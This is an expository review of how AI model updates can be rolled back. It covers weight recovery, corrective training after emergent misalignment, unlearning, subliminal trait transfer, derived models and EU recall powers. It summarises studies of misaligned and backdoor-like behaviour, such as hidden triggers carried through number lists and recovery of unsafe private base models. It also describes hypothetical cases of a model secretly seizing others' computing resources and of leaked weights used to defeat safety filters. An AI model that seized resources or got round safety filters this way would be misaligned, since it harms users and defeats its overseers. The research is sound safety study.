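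If three copies of a table of numbers each have a different row altered, every row is intact in at least two copies, so comparing them reveals the original table. A merged adapter may change every number in a matrix, but the changes follow only a few patterns because the adapter is the product of two thin matrices. Horwitz and colleagues used the average of all the versions as a rough first guess at the base. They then estimated each adapter from the strongest patterns in the difference between its version and the guess, subtracted each estimate from its version, and averaged the results to get a new guess. Repeating these steps brought the guess closer to the base.

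The error is the base-10 logarithm of the squared difference between the recovered and true weights, averaged over the layers. An error of −16 means that a recovered weight typically differs from the true one by about one hundred-millionth.

| Model | Versions used | Error of a tuned version | Error after recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision Transformer (classifies images) | 5 | −4.6 | −15.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (generates images) | 5 | −6.9 | −17.8 |
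| Mistral-7B, trained to follow instructions | 12 | −8.7 | −16.5 |
| Mistral-7B, then trained on human-style preferences | 8 | −9.9 | −22.1 |

The recovered models also behaved almost like the originals. On a scale where zero means identical images, images from a tuned Stable Diffusion scored 0.514 when compared with the original model's, and those from the recovered model scored 0.009. The adapters in this test came from a public website, so the method doesn't depend on versions prepared in a laboratory.

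The recovered weights are an estimate. Their cryptographic hash would probably not match the lost file's, and the developer would have to repeat at least some of the tests. If the developer had merged the versions in a coarse number format such as bfloat16, the result would presumably be less accurate. The method needs several versions with the same base and does not cover full fine-tuning, in which training may change every weight freely. Horwitz and colleagues considered that probably the hardest case.

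Outsiders can use the same method to recover a base model that the developer kept private, for instance because it lacked safety training. Horwitz and colleagues knew of no defence and noted that a developer cannot retract versions it has already published.

Very small changes can be reversed using a single model. Developers sometimes edit one fact in a model, such as who runs a company, by directly changing a few of its weight matrices. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) reports reversing such edits with high accuracy from the edited weights alone, without knowing what the edit was. The method works because such an edit stands out among the strongest patterns in the changed matrices.

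*Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026) comes closest to the bank's problem. Its method reversed chosen edits while largely preserving the others, and the model's general abilities stayed close to those of the edited model. The method assumes that the edits remain separable in the weights. According to the paper, this should hold only for a moderate number of edits. Ordinary fine-tuning spreads its changes much more widely than an edit to one fact, so these results may not carry over.

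### Training the unwanted behaviour away

A developer can also leave the bad update in place and train the model further. Researchers have tested this on emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user, and the model also began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI reproduced emergent misalignment by training a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, then tried to reverse it with further training. After only 35 training steps on secure code, 0.1 per cent of the model's answers to the test questions were misaligned, which amounted to a single ambiguous answer. Training on correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5 per cent misaligned, even though the advice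 was unrelated to the original fault.

After 180 steps, some kinds of bad behaviour were still above their original level on a broader set of tests. The model corrected with health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one corrected with secure code. Unrelated good examples seem to have suppressed bad behaviour in general better than they removed the habit of writing insecure code. A developer who has only such examples should therefore test for the original fault separately.

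Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, cast doubt on how quickly such corrections work. They trained Qwen2.5-14B alternately on bad and good financial advice. At first, 40 good examples seemed to repair the model, and it then stayed aligned even when they trained it on bad advice again. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid repair largely disappeared, and training the model on more bad advice could misalign it again.

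Rao and colleagues showed that the effect of a difference in style between good and bad examples can be mistaken for a lasting repair. They used one model, different data and only eight test questions, so they have not refuted the result from GPT-4o. Researchers measuring corrective training should match the length of the good and bad examples and check whether the fault returns when the model is given similar bad data again.

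Good examples may not be necessary if the developer has an aligned model to copy. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (2026) describes training misaligned models to match an aligned model's probabilities for every possible next token. Misalignment fell to near zero even though the training text consisted of 800 of the unsafe examples that had caused it. A developer who has lost the old weights would need full access to another aligned model's probabilities. The corrected model might also pick up other traits from the model it copies.

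### The pull towards earlier behaviour

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, offered an explanation for why fine-tuning is easy to undo. A language model learns from an enormous amount of text in pre-training and from far less in fine-tuning. They argued that any further training therefore disturbs the fine-tuned behaviour much more than the pre-trained behaviour, and they compared this to two springs joined end to end. The same force stretches the weak spring further than the stiff one. In their theory, the size of a dataset plays the part of stiffness:

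(size of dataset 1) × (change 1) ≈ (size of dataset 2) × (change 2)

If the pre-training data were 1,000 times as large as the fine-tuning data, a small amount of further training would worsen the model's fit to the fine-tuning data roughly 1,000 times as much as its fit to the pre-training data. Ji and colleagues call this property elasticity.

In the first of two tests, researchers saved three checkpoints during fine-tuning, then trained later checkpoints on text written by earlier ones and earlier checkpoints on text written by later ones. In all 27 comparisons, across three models and three datasets, going back produced a lower training loss than going forward. With one model and dataset, the loss was 0.1589 going back and 0.2018 going forward. In another comparison, the losses were almost equal, at 0.1719 and 0.1721. The lower losses are limited evidence that going back is easier, because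 text from an earlier checkpoint may simply be easier to predict.

In the second test, Ji and colleagues trained models to write positive film reviews or safe answers, using between 1,000 and 10,000 examples, and then trained them on a smaller number of opposite examples. Models trained on more of the positive or safe examples started out better but declined faster. The decline then slowed, as the theory predicts for a model that is already close to its pre-trained behaviour. Larger models, and models with more pre-training, also declined faster at first. But the largest model in that comparison had only seven billion parameters, and Ji and colleagues did not test elasticity through all of pre-training and alignment.

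*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) adopts this account and extends it to individual training examples. The experiments by Rao and colleagues fit the account only loosely. Training on good advice needed smaller weight changes than training on bad advice, which suggests a pull towards earlier behaviour. But their starting model had already had alignment training, so the pull was towards its aligned behaviour rather than its behaviour after pre-training alone.

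Elasticity would not give the bank the rollback it wants. If the model drifts back towards its pre-trained state, it may lose the summer and autumn updates along with the spring one. The theory also gives no reason to expect the drift to stop at the version before spring.

### Whether unlearned material comes back

Unlearning means training a model to lose specific knowledge or skills, such as private data or hazardous information, while keeping the rest. Many methods fine-tune the model on the material to be removed, so unlearning is itself an update that later training can undo.

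In one experiment in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), unlearning cut the language model Yi-6B's score on the targeted material from 78.90 to 0.00, and brief retraining brought it back to 78.21. The distance between the model's internal activity on that material and the original model's was 31.66 after unlearning and only 1.04 after retraining. Special prompts and storing the weights at lower precision did not bring the knowledge back, so a tester who only asked questions would have concluded that it was gone.

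A model that quickly regains lost knowledge may be learning it afresh, so a quick recovery does not prove that the knowledge was there all along. *Learning with Unlearning* (2026) includes a control for this. An image classifier learned five tasks in turn, and the experimenters deleted one class of images from it after the third. In two variants of their method, the classifier finished with an average accuracy of about 96 per cent but recognised only about 5 per cent of images in the deleted class. After brief training on that class, accuracy on it rose to between 76 and 99 per cent in every version tested, including one that had never seen the class before, so fast relearning could not be used to tell whether a model had had the class deleted or had never learned it.

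Stronger evidence comes from retraining on text that doesn't contain the missing knowledge. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) reports that models treated with two existing unlearning methods regained their original scores on a test of hazardous knowledge after training on ordinary encyclopedia articles. The models are unlikely to have learned such specialised material from general articles, so the knowledge had probably remained in their weights. The paper's own method was more resistant to training on these articles but failed when the text covered related subjects. None of the methods tested withstood deliberate retraining. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) also describes current unlearning techniques as fragile.

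A developer who controls the weights can save the unlearning change and add it again after each later fine-tune, which *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* describes as a low-compute way to keep the knowledge out. This would suit a provider that fine-tunes a hosted model for its customers. It would not work for an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads the weights can retrain them without adding the change again.

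None of this fully solves the bank's problem. In the image-classifier experiment, the deletion came before the later tasks, but the bank wants to delete something after later updates have built on it. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) lists combining unlearning with continued learning as an open question, along with the gradual loss of performance when a model processes many removal requests.

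### Shallow changes and lasting traces

Some of these results suggest that fine-tuning is shallow and that a little more training undoes it, while others suggest that it leaves lasting traces. Both can be true because the researchers measured different things.

Wang and colleagues based their near-zero figures on a fixed set of general questions. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested what such questions miss. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The corrected model gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions, and its score on a test of truthfulness had not dropped meaningfully. The researchers then repeated the questions but told the model to format its answers as Python code, a format that resembled the insecure code in its training data. Misaligned answers rose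 to 0.41 per cent, compared with zero for the original GPT-4o.

That rate is low enough to miss easily. A tester who sent 100 prompts of this kind would see no misaligned answer about two times in three. Mixing good and bad examples in a single round of training produced a much larger effect. A model trained on 90 per cent insecure code gave misaligned answers to the usual questions less than 0.4 per cent of the time, but 25 per cent of the time when the coding instruction was included. Corrective training afterwards is therefore useful, though it does not restore the original model.

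Internal measurements can reveal changes before they show up in behaviour. Wang and colleagues found a pattern of activity in GPT-4o that they associated with a "toxic persona". It became more active when only 5 per cent of the training examples were bad, even though the model still scored zero on their misalignment test. Rao and colleagues tracked the direction in which the adapter's weights were moving and found no consistent link with misaligned answers. This does not contradict Wang and colleagues' result, which was based on activity while the model was running rather than on movement in the weights.

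*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) shows that an AI agent can often work out what a model was fine-tuned for by comparing its internal activity with that of an earlier version. However, nobody had tried to reverse the fine-tuning in the models it compared, and the method requires the earlier version, which a developer in this situation may not have. Internal traces also do not always last. In the Yi-6B experiment, the trace of the unlearning almost vanished after retraining.

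The real disagreement between Wang and colleagues and Rao and colleagues is over how quickly corrective training works, since both judged this by the share of misaligned answers. Repeating the GPT-4o experiment with good and bad examples of equal length would help settle it.

Until then, a developer who corrects a model without its old weights should test it with prompts that resemble the faulty training data as well as with the usual questions. The bank could do this because it still has the spring data. A company that received an already fine-tuned model might not know what the faulty data looked like, and would then have to guess which prompts could bring the fault back.

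## Copies and derived models that a rollback does not reach

A developer can roll back only the copies it controls. Suppose a company publishes release 3 of an open-weight model and learns a month later that the model gives unsafe advice about combining medicines. The company deletes release 3 from its download page and recommends release 2. By then, other people may have copies of release 3, models they built from it, and text it generated.

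### How a withdrawn release survives

Only the people who downloaded release 3 can delete their copies and install release 2. A hospital that follows the company's announcements will probably hear of the withdrawal, but a student with the file on an old laptop may not, and the company may have no way to contact the student.

To roll back, people who fine-tuned release 3 have to repeat the training on release 2, using their original data. They will usually know which model they started from, though their own customers may not. If they published a separate adapter, it works properly only with a copy of release 3. Deleting the public copies of release 3 would therefore stop new users from running the adapter, but people who already have both files could still run it.

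Merging means combining the weights of several models, for example by averaging them. If somebody averages release 3 with a legal model and a translation model, release 3 contributes a third of every weight in the result. Whoever did this can repeat the merge without release 3, but someone who later merges the result with a fourth model may never have heard of release 3.

Compressed copies are easier to roll back. A common compression method, quantisation, stores each weight with fewer bits so that the model fits on a smaller machine. Whoever compressed release 3 can do the same to release 2 if they see the announcement. The company can't easily find the compressed files, because compression changes the cryptographic hash and a search for exact copies would miss them.

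All these routes require the weights, but two others need only the model's answers, so they also affect hosted models. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student's developer can undo this most reliably by returning to a checkpoint from before the distillation. If they kept records, they know where the training data came from, but they may see no reason to act when the data contains nothing about medicines.

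The last route is usually accidental. People publish a model's answers on websites, and other developers collect those pages for training. They could in theory remove the answers and retrain, but probably none of them would know there was anything to reverse, because web pages rarely state which model wrote the text, let alone which release.

### Family trees on Hugging Face

Some derived models leave a public record. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. They collected each model's metadata, including labels that name its parent and the type of relationship (fine-tuning, merging, an adapter or quantisation). These labels let them draw a family tree for each original model.

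One tree of 146 derived models, spanning five generations, begins with IBM's language model Granite 3.1. Granite 3.1 has 18 direct children, of which 13 are quantised versions and five are fine-tuned. The other 128 models all descend from two of the fine-tuned children. If IBM wanted to withdraw Granite 3.1, it could try to warn the developers of the 18 children, but the warning would reach most of the tree only if the developers of those two models passed it on.

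Across the whole site, Laufer and colleagues counted about 191,000 links between a model and one fine-tuned directly from it, and about 41,000 chains of three generations. Some trees are nearly 40 generations deep. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026) reports 3.02 million recorded links for a July 2025 snapshot with the same number of models, 1.86 million. That total also covers merges, adapters and quantised versions, but it is still surprisingly high for that many models, some of which list no parent. The 191,000 figure is a safer guide to fine-tuning.

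Both studies can count only recorded relationships. The trees can't distinguish an original model from an undeclared copy, because neither has a listed parent. The trees also leave out copies on private computers. The parent label contains an author and a model name, so if a company replaces the weights without changing the name, the label does not show which release a derived model came from.

Written documentation fills few of these gaps. About 67 per cent of the models had a model card, a page describing what a model does and how its developer made it. Cards were missing far more often among models with no recorded relatives, the group that would include any undeclared copies. Among related models, the parent's card was on average about twice as long as the child's, and about 30 per cent of derived models had cards containing phrases such as "automatically generated". A developer reading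 a derived model's card may not find a warning that appeared on the original's.

A company might try to solve this with a licence that requires everyone to stop using any release the company withdraws, and to pass the same condition on. Laufer and colleagues' results suggest that the condition would often get lost. In about 15 per cent of 320,065 parent-child pairs, the child had a different licence from its parent, and the changes were mostly from restrictive licences to permissive ones. Google's Gemma licence, for example, requires people who share a derived model to include a copy of its terms. When this licence changed between parent and child, it most often became one of two permissive licences with no such requirement.

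### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A model trained on a withdrawn model's answers can still pick up its fault even if the developer deletes the answers that show it. Cloud and colleagues found this in 2025 and published their results in *Nature* the following year. They instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed any answer that contained anything but numbers, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the rest. The student model began to name the owl as its favourite animal more often. They called the effect subliminal learning.

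*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment with 100,000 lists of numbers from each teacher. When asked which animal it loved, the original model named a cat in 8 per cent of answers. Students trained on numbers from a cat-loving teacher did so in 42 per cent, and students of a cat-hating teacher in 39 per cent, so in this case they mostly learned the subject and not the teacher's attitude to it. Attitude did matter for the colour crimson. Students of a teacher that loved crimson named it as their favourite in 65 per cent of answers, compared with 3 per cent for students of a teacher that hated it.

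In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, the effect appeared when teacher and student came from the same base model, but not when they came from different ones, such as GPT-4.1 and a Qwen model. The likely reason can be illustrated with a toy model that has a single weight, w, outputs the number 2w and has an owl score of 3w. At w = 1, it outputs 2 and has an owl score of 3. Raising w to 1.2 produces a teacher that outputs 2.4 and has a higher owl score, 3.6. A student that starts at w = 1 and learns to output 2.4 must also raise w to 1.2, so its owl score rises to 3.6 even though its training data contained no mention of owls. A different model might also output 2w but have an owl score of 5 − w. Learning to output 2.4 would then lower its score from 4 to 3.8.

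Real models have so many weights that a student can match the numbers in many ways, and it usually acquires only part of the trait. But experiments support the idea that accidental connections inside the model carry the signal. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, added the same random noise to the weights of teacher and student. The effect became 1.9 times as strong in one model and 1.3 times in another, whereas the noise should have weakened it if the numbers had carried meaningful associations, such as nine for a cat's nine lives. Accidental connections would also explain why Cloud and colleagues could not identify the trait by having another AI model inspect the data.

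Traits less harmless than a liking for cats can pass from teacher to student in the same way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters and then trained a student on the teacher's answers to unrelated questions. The student's letter-counting accuracy rose from 27.3 to 59.8 per cent, compared with 95.2 per cent for the teacher. They trained another teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student was trained only on numbers, yet it answered in French to 23.5 per cent of prompts with a woman's name and to none with a man's name. A tester who did not know the trigger could easily miss such a fault.

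The same-base condition is less strict than it first appeared. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many students on numbers from a teacher with a favourite animal and compared them with control students whose numbers came from a teacher without that preference. The table gives the share of students with a stronger preference for the animal than any control, and the typical increase in preference among those students.

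| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia models with different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo, two separate model families | 14% | 2.5 points |

Sharing a base therefore made the effect much stronger but was not necessary. Most of Tang and colleagues' detailed experiments used very small models, and their strongest results between different Pythia models often came after training long enough to damage the student's general language ability. When they trained students on the teacher's probabilities for each next word instead of on finished text, models with the same base had no consistent advantage. In that setup, part of the trait passed through the probabilities of animal names, so the channel was less hidden.

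The effect is also fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it depended on the size of the adapter and disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. In one test, a student named a wolf in 50.4 per cent of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in 12.9 per cent without it. They saw no effect in Llama 3.1, where Hadley and Gultepe produced a very strong one. Tang and colleagues later obtained the effect while fine-tuning all the weights of a small model, so the title of Nief and colleagues' paper overstates the case. Still, a developer can't assume that any particular trait will pass to a student, or that a test with a different system prompt would reveal it.

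The company that withdrew release 3 has more reason to worry about this than an outsider, because its own models are more likely to share a base. If it had used release 3 to write training exercises for release 4, returning to release 2 would remove the unsafe advice for now, but release 4 might bring some of it back, even if staff had deleted every exercise that mentioned medicines. The size of the risk is unknown, because none of these experiments involved a commercial release that its developer had withdrawn, and most used teacher models deliberately given a strong trait. A simple precaution is to label training data with the release that produced it, so that the company can discard everything release 3 wrote.

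The labels should also cover models that graded outputs during training. Kim and Choi (2026) report in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* that a judge model can pass a trait to a student through scores alone, while the student trains only on its own text.

A developer who did not keep such labels may still be able to check the student. Amjith and colleagues translated the changes in a student's weights into the words they made more likely, and this identified the trait of nearly every student. The method needs the base model but not the training data. The traits it identified were simple ones, such as animals and colours, which may be easier to find than a tendency to give bad medical advice.

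### How far ordinary software differs

A railway supplier or an airline that finds a fault can work through its records of every installation, but IBM has no list of everyone who uses Granite 3.1. The 146 derived models on Hugging Face are only the ones that somebody declared as derived.

However, this contrast partly reflects the difference between regulated fleets and everything else. Programmers have long copied open-source code into their own products, and the developer of a faulty library can't remove it from those products. A train operator could also record which open-weight model each of its trains runs, together with the file's hash, and then replace that model as reliably as any other software.

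The part of a merged model that came from release 3 is spread across all the weights, so it cannot be cut out the way a programmer can cut faulty lines out of a product's source code.

Hosted models have an advantage over trains and downloaded models because the provider itself can switch every user back to an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Users can't keep running the faulty model, but they may keep its answers or train other models on them.

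Copies that make a model hard to withdraw can also make a rollback possible. If a company goes out of business or loses a checkpoint, anyone with a downloaded copy can restore the exact release and prove it by comparing hashes. Anthropic's promise to preserve its models lasts only as long as the company does, whereas thousands of people may hold copies of a popular open-weight model. Fine-tuned descendants can also help recover the original, if there are enough of them for Horwitz and colleagues' method. Users of open weights can also keep a version they trust when the developer issues a worse one, unlike companies whose applications depend on a hosted version.

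An open release therefore helps preserve good versions but also makes bad ones harder to remove. Which effect matters more depends on the fault. A chatbot that flatters its users is tolerable if a few thousand people keep using an old copy, but a model that helps someone make a weapon might do great damage with a single user.

### What EU law can order

The EU's AI Act contains separate powers over AI systems and over the general-purpose models inside them. The duties in Article 20 cover high-risk systems, such as certain medical products, but do not yet apply. Once they do, a provider with reason to think that its system breaks the rules will have to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate, and inform the businesses that supply and use it.

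The Act uses "withdrawal" more narrowly than engineers do. Withdrawing a system means preventing further supply, while recalling it means trying to get it back from the organisations using it, take it out of service or disable it. The company in the example withdrew release 3, in the Act's sense, when it deleted the download page. A recall would have to deal with the copies.

The European Commission has the exclusive power to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models (*Article 88*). It can require a provider to supply documents and information (*Article 91*). Since 2 August 2026, it can also request that a provider comply with its basic duties, reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has identified, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model (*Article 93*). The Commission can fine a provider that does not comply with such a request.

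Before making a request, the Commission's AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk (roughly, one powerful enough to cause harm across the EU) offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that offer binding and take no further action. Providers also have procedural rights, which come from the EU's general law on product safety checks, according to one of the Act's recitals.

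These powers can still apply to a model whose weights are published free of charge. Under the Act, a free release counts as making a model available on the market if it happens in the course of a commercial activity, according to Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*, an unofficial copy of the text. A company that gives away a model to promote its paid services would probably be covered, but a student who shares a merged model as a hobby might not be.

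The Commission can address its request to the provider of release 3, but the provider cannot disable files on other people's computers, because ordinary weights contain no remote switch. In a recall, the provider could still delete its own files, ask Hugging Face and similar sites to remove copies, write to the developers of recorded descendants, and publish the hashes of affected files so that users can check what they have. O'Brien and colleagues suggest using American rules on consumer product recall notices as a guide to what the recall announcement should contain. These steps would reach careful users and public websites, but would do little about someone who wanted to keep the model because of its fault.

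Under Article 93, the Commission can remove a model or reduce its risk. The article does not mention restoring an earlier version, though a provider could offer release 2 as a replacement.

### Keeping control before and after release

Because recall does little once weights are public, some proposals focus on what developers do beforehand. In a staged release, a developer first gives access to a few people or publishes less capable versions, then widens access if no serious problem appears. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in 2019, when it published smaller versions months before the largest one. The company with the medical fault could have offered release 3 as a hosted model for six months before publishing the weights, so that a rollback during that time would have reached every user.

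Staged release helps only with faults that appear during the early stages. A rare combination of medicines might not come up in six months, and a later discovery by other researchers can make an old model more dangerous than when its developer tested it. Publishing the weights is also the only stage the developer can't reverse.

For models that stay under their developers' control, O'Brien and colleagues advise developers in *Deployment Corrections* to record who has access to a model, which partners hold the full weights and where each copy runs. Developers should also decide in advance who may order a shutdown, so that staff can act at night without waiting for the chief executive.

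The previous release may not be safe either. If a developer can't tell whether going back would solve the problem, it may have to withdraw one or more earlier versions too. In one hypothetical case, a model secretly takes over other users' computing resources. The company shuts it down and won't restore any older model without first testing whether that model could do the same.

In another of their cases, somebody leaks the weights of a powerful model, and people use the model to devise prompts that get past the safety filters of a competitor's hosted model. The competitor can't withdraw the leaked model, so it takes its own offline. It then obtains a copy of the leaked weights and uses them to train better defences before restoring service. Meanwhile, regulators and other companies discuss whether to roll other hosted models back to less capable versions.

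O'Brien and colleagues also distinguish containing an incident from repairing the model. If a model has designed a dangerous virus and the user has already circulated the design, it is too late to contain the incident by blocking that user. The developer can still change the model so that it does not produce another such design.

Later work has kept the proposal largely intact. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) places these corrections within a wider system of defences and adds that they depend on continuous logging and on thresholds for when to use them. The larger change is that, since August 2026, the Commission has had the legal power to request that any provider in the EU market withdraw a dangerous model. O'Brien and colleagues worried that a company that did this voluntarily would lose customers to less careful competitors. The new power reduces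 that disadvantage for hosted models, but it does not retrieve weights that a company has already published.

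## What is lost or exposed by returning to an earlier version

Even when a developer controls every copy of a model, returning to an older version removes the newer one's improvements and may disrupt users who have adapted their prompts and software to the newer one. The older version may also have security weaknesses that attackers have since learned to exploit.

### What average accuracy hides

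Suppose a company tests both versions of a model on the same 1,000 cases. The old version is right on 900 and the new one on 920.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 870 | 30 |
| Old version wrong | 50 | 50 |

The negative flip rate is the share of all cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. Here it is 30 out of 1,000, or 3 per cent. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, defined it this way for image classifiers. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide by only the cases the old version got right, which would give 30 out of 900, or 3.3 per cent.

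Rolling back corrects the 30 negative flips but loses the 50 gains. Average accuracy falls by only two points, although 80 answers change between right and wrong. The company can't work out the number of negative flips from the two averages alone, because any number from 0 to 80 would fit. It also has to look at the individual cases. If the 30 flips are missed warnings about dangerous combinations of medicines and the 50 gains are correct answers about opening hours, it should probably roll back.

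### How much versions differ

Yan and colleagues measured how many flips retraining alone can cause by comparing two image classifiers with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. Each was right on 78.3 per cent of the test images, but their results differed on 10.4 per cent. If half of those differences were negative flips, replacing one model with the other would produce a negative flip rate of 5.2 per cent.

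Developers can reduce the problem during training. Yan and colleagues trained a new model to imitate the old one, with extra weight on images that the old one had classified correctly. In one test, this cut the negative flip rate from 6.44 to 2.35 per cent, while the overall error rate rose only from 30.29 to 30.47 per cent.

Language models behave similarly. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Apple, compared Llama 1 with its successor, Llama 2, after both were fine-tuned for the same tasks. On a test of choosing the most plausible ending for a passage, accuracy rose only from 72.74 to 72.91 per cent, but 10.27 per cent of answers changed from right to wrong (the negative flip rate). A specially trained adapter cut that rate by about 40 per cent. The paper also counted cases in which one wrong answer replaced another, because users may have learned to work around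 the old mistake.

The most careful comparison of hosted models is Xu and Wu's *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026). They put 900 test questions to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 50 times each, changing only the model's name in the request. They counted a question as reliably better or worse only if the share of correct answers changed by at least 20 percentage points and the change was statistically significant. The table shows the results for the update from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol.

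| Test | Change in average score | Questions reliably worse | Questions reliably better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level knowledge | +1.4 points | 4.4% | 7.6% |
| Olympiad mathematics | −4.1 points | 15.0% | 9.0% |
| Following instructions | −3.9 points | 13.3% | 6.7% |

A customer who went back to GPT-5.5 because of the mathematics results would get better answers on 15 per cent of those questions and worse answers on 9 per cent. Xu and Wu deliberately chose tests on which the models had room to change, so the differences might be smaller on a customer's own workload.

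The value of a rollback can also depend on whether people or software use the answers. When Xu and Wu ignored superficial differences in format, the 3.9-point decline in following instructions shrank to 0.04 points. A rollback might therefore help a customer a lot if software processes the answers, while a customer whose staff read them might hardly notice.

Testing each question once would have been misleading. When Xu and Wu picked one answer at random for each question and model, 175 questions across all their comparisons looked like negative flips, but only 87 of them were reliably worse. This method also missed 115 of the 202 cases that were reliably worse.

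A company can also roll back only some answers, if it keeps both versions running. Sheng and Lu tried to predict which answers an update had made worse, so that the system could send only those questions to the old model. Low confidence in the new model's answer was the best predictor on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. On harder mathematics and programming, comparing the two models' probabilities helped more often. No single predictor worked best for every update, and the models had only seven to nine billion parameters, so partial rollback is still a proof of concept.

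### Prompts, thresholds and habits

Companies often rewrite their prompts when they change models. The software company Tursio built its search product on GPT-4-32k, and its prompts passed every test on that model. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same prompts passed 98 per cent of tests on GPT-4.1 and 97.3 per cent on GPT-4.5-preview. GPT-4.1 followed instructions more literally and was worse at inferring what they left out. After Tursio's engineers rewrote the prompts with explicit rules and examples, GPT-4.1 passed every test.

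If Tursio had gone back to GPT-4-32k, it would have had to choose between its old and new prompts. It had tested the old prompts on that model, but would have had none for features added since the change. Tripathi and colleagues report no test of the new prompts on GPT-4-32k. Some of the new prompts had grown from a few lines to a page, and GPT-4.1 accepts up to a million tokens, far more than the older model. A request that relied on this capacity would not fit within GPT-4-32k's limit.

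Evidence from other models suggests that a tuned prompt usually loses some of its benefit elsewhere but seldom becomes useless:

- For software engineering tasks, a model's own tuned prompt raised its score by 3.5 points on average, and another model's prompt raised it by 1.3, according to *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* (2026).
- On chess puzzles, 31 of 49 transfers between models improved accuracy and 16 reduced it, according to *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026).
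- On a test of logical inference, borrowed prompts lowered accuracy by 1.4 points on average, according to *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026).

These experiments moved prompts between different models, not back to an earlier version of the same model, so they are only indirect evidence about rollback.

Malformed output is a more serious risk than a slightly lower score, since one malformed answer can stop the program that reads it. Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, looked for a replacement for Claude 3 Haiku in a question-answering service that handles 5.3 million chats a month. They rejected two models that could not consistently produce the XML format the service needs. A third had the same problem until they added examples to the prompt. But on one of the models they chose, the original prompt did about as well as the versions adapted for it. A company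 planning a rollback should check the output format first.

A threshold set for the new model can fail after a rollback without any error message. Suppose the new version of the X-ray classifier from the medical example gives higher scores than the old one, and hospitals have raised the threshold for flagging an image from 0.4 to 0.6. The old model scored 90 of every 100 misplaced tubes above 0.4, but only 55 above 0.6. If the company restores the old model and the threshold stays at 0.6, the software will miss 45 of every 100 misplaced tubes instead of 10.

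Users also adapt their prompts to a new model. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) asked 1,893 people to reproduce a picture with an image generator. People using DALL-E 3 got closer than people using DALL-E 2, but running the DALL-E 2 users' prompts on DALL-E 3 produced only 51 per cent of the improvement. The rest came from people changing how they wrote prompts. A rollback would not reverse those habits. Some users also become attached to a particular version, as the objections to the loss of GPT-4o showed.

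### Whether the old hosted version is still there

In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) studied public code changes that developers made to replace hosted models retired by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. He estimates that developers made 82 per cent of these changes after the shutdown date. Not all of those applications had failed, but about 40 per cent of the late changes were repairs to working products. The typical change added six lines of code in applications that only sent prompts and nearly 700 in those that used a fine-tuned model, because the fine-tuning did not carry over to the new base model.

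Longer notice seems to help. Developers made 89 per cent of changes late when Anthropic retired models with 60 to 114 days' notice, but only 13 per cent when OpenAI gave a year's notice for its Assistants API. That comparison exaggerates the effect of notice, because leaving the Assistants API meant rewriting code, which may itself have made developers plan ahead.

A model may also change while its name stays the same. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 hosted models from 10 providers over more than four months. The checks compared the probabilities of a single token and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 were in open-weight models, which customers might expect to stay the same because their weights are published. *Silent Updates* (2026) warns that, after such a change, a published evaluation may describe a different model from the one people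 are using.

Customers can protect themselves with a fixed set of tests. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends running such a set whenever the model, the prompts or the documents change substantially. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes blocking an update until someone has reviewed any failures. Customers who want to be able to return reliably to an older version should periodically run the same tests on it with their current prompts and review any failures.

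### How a downgrade attack works

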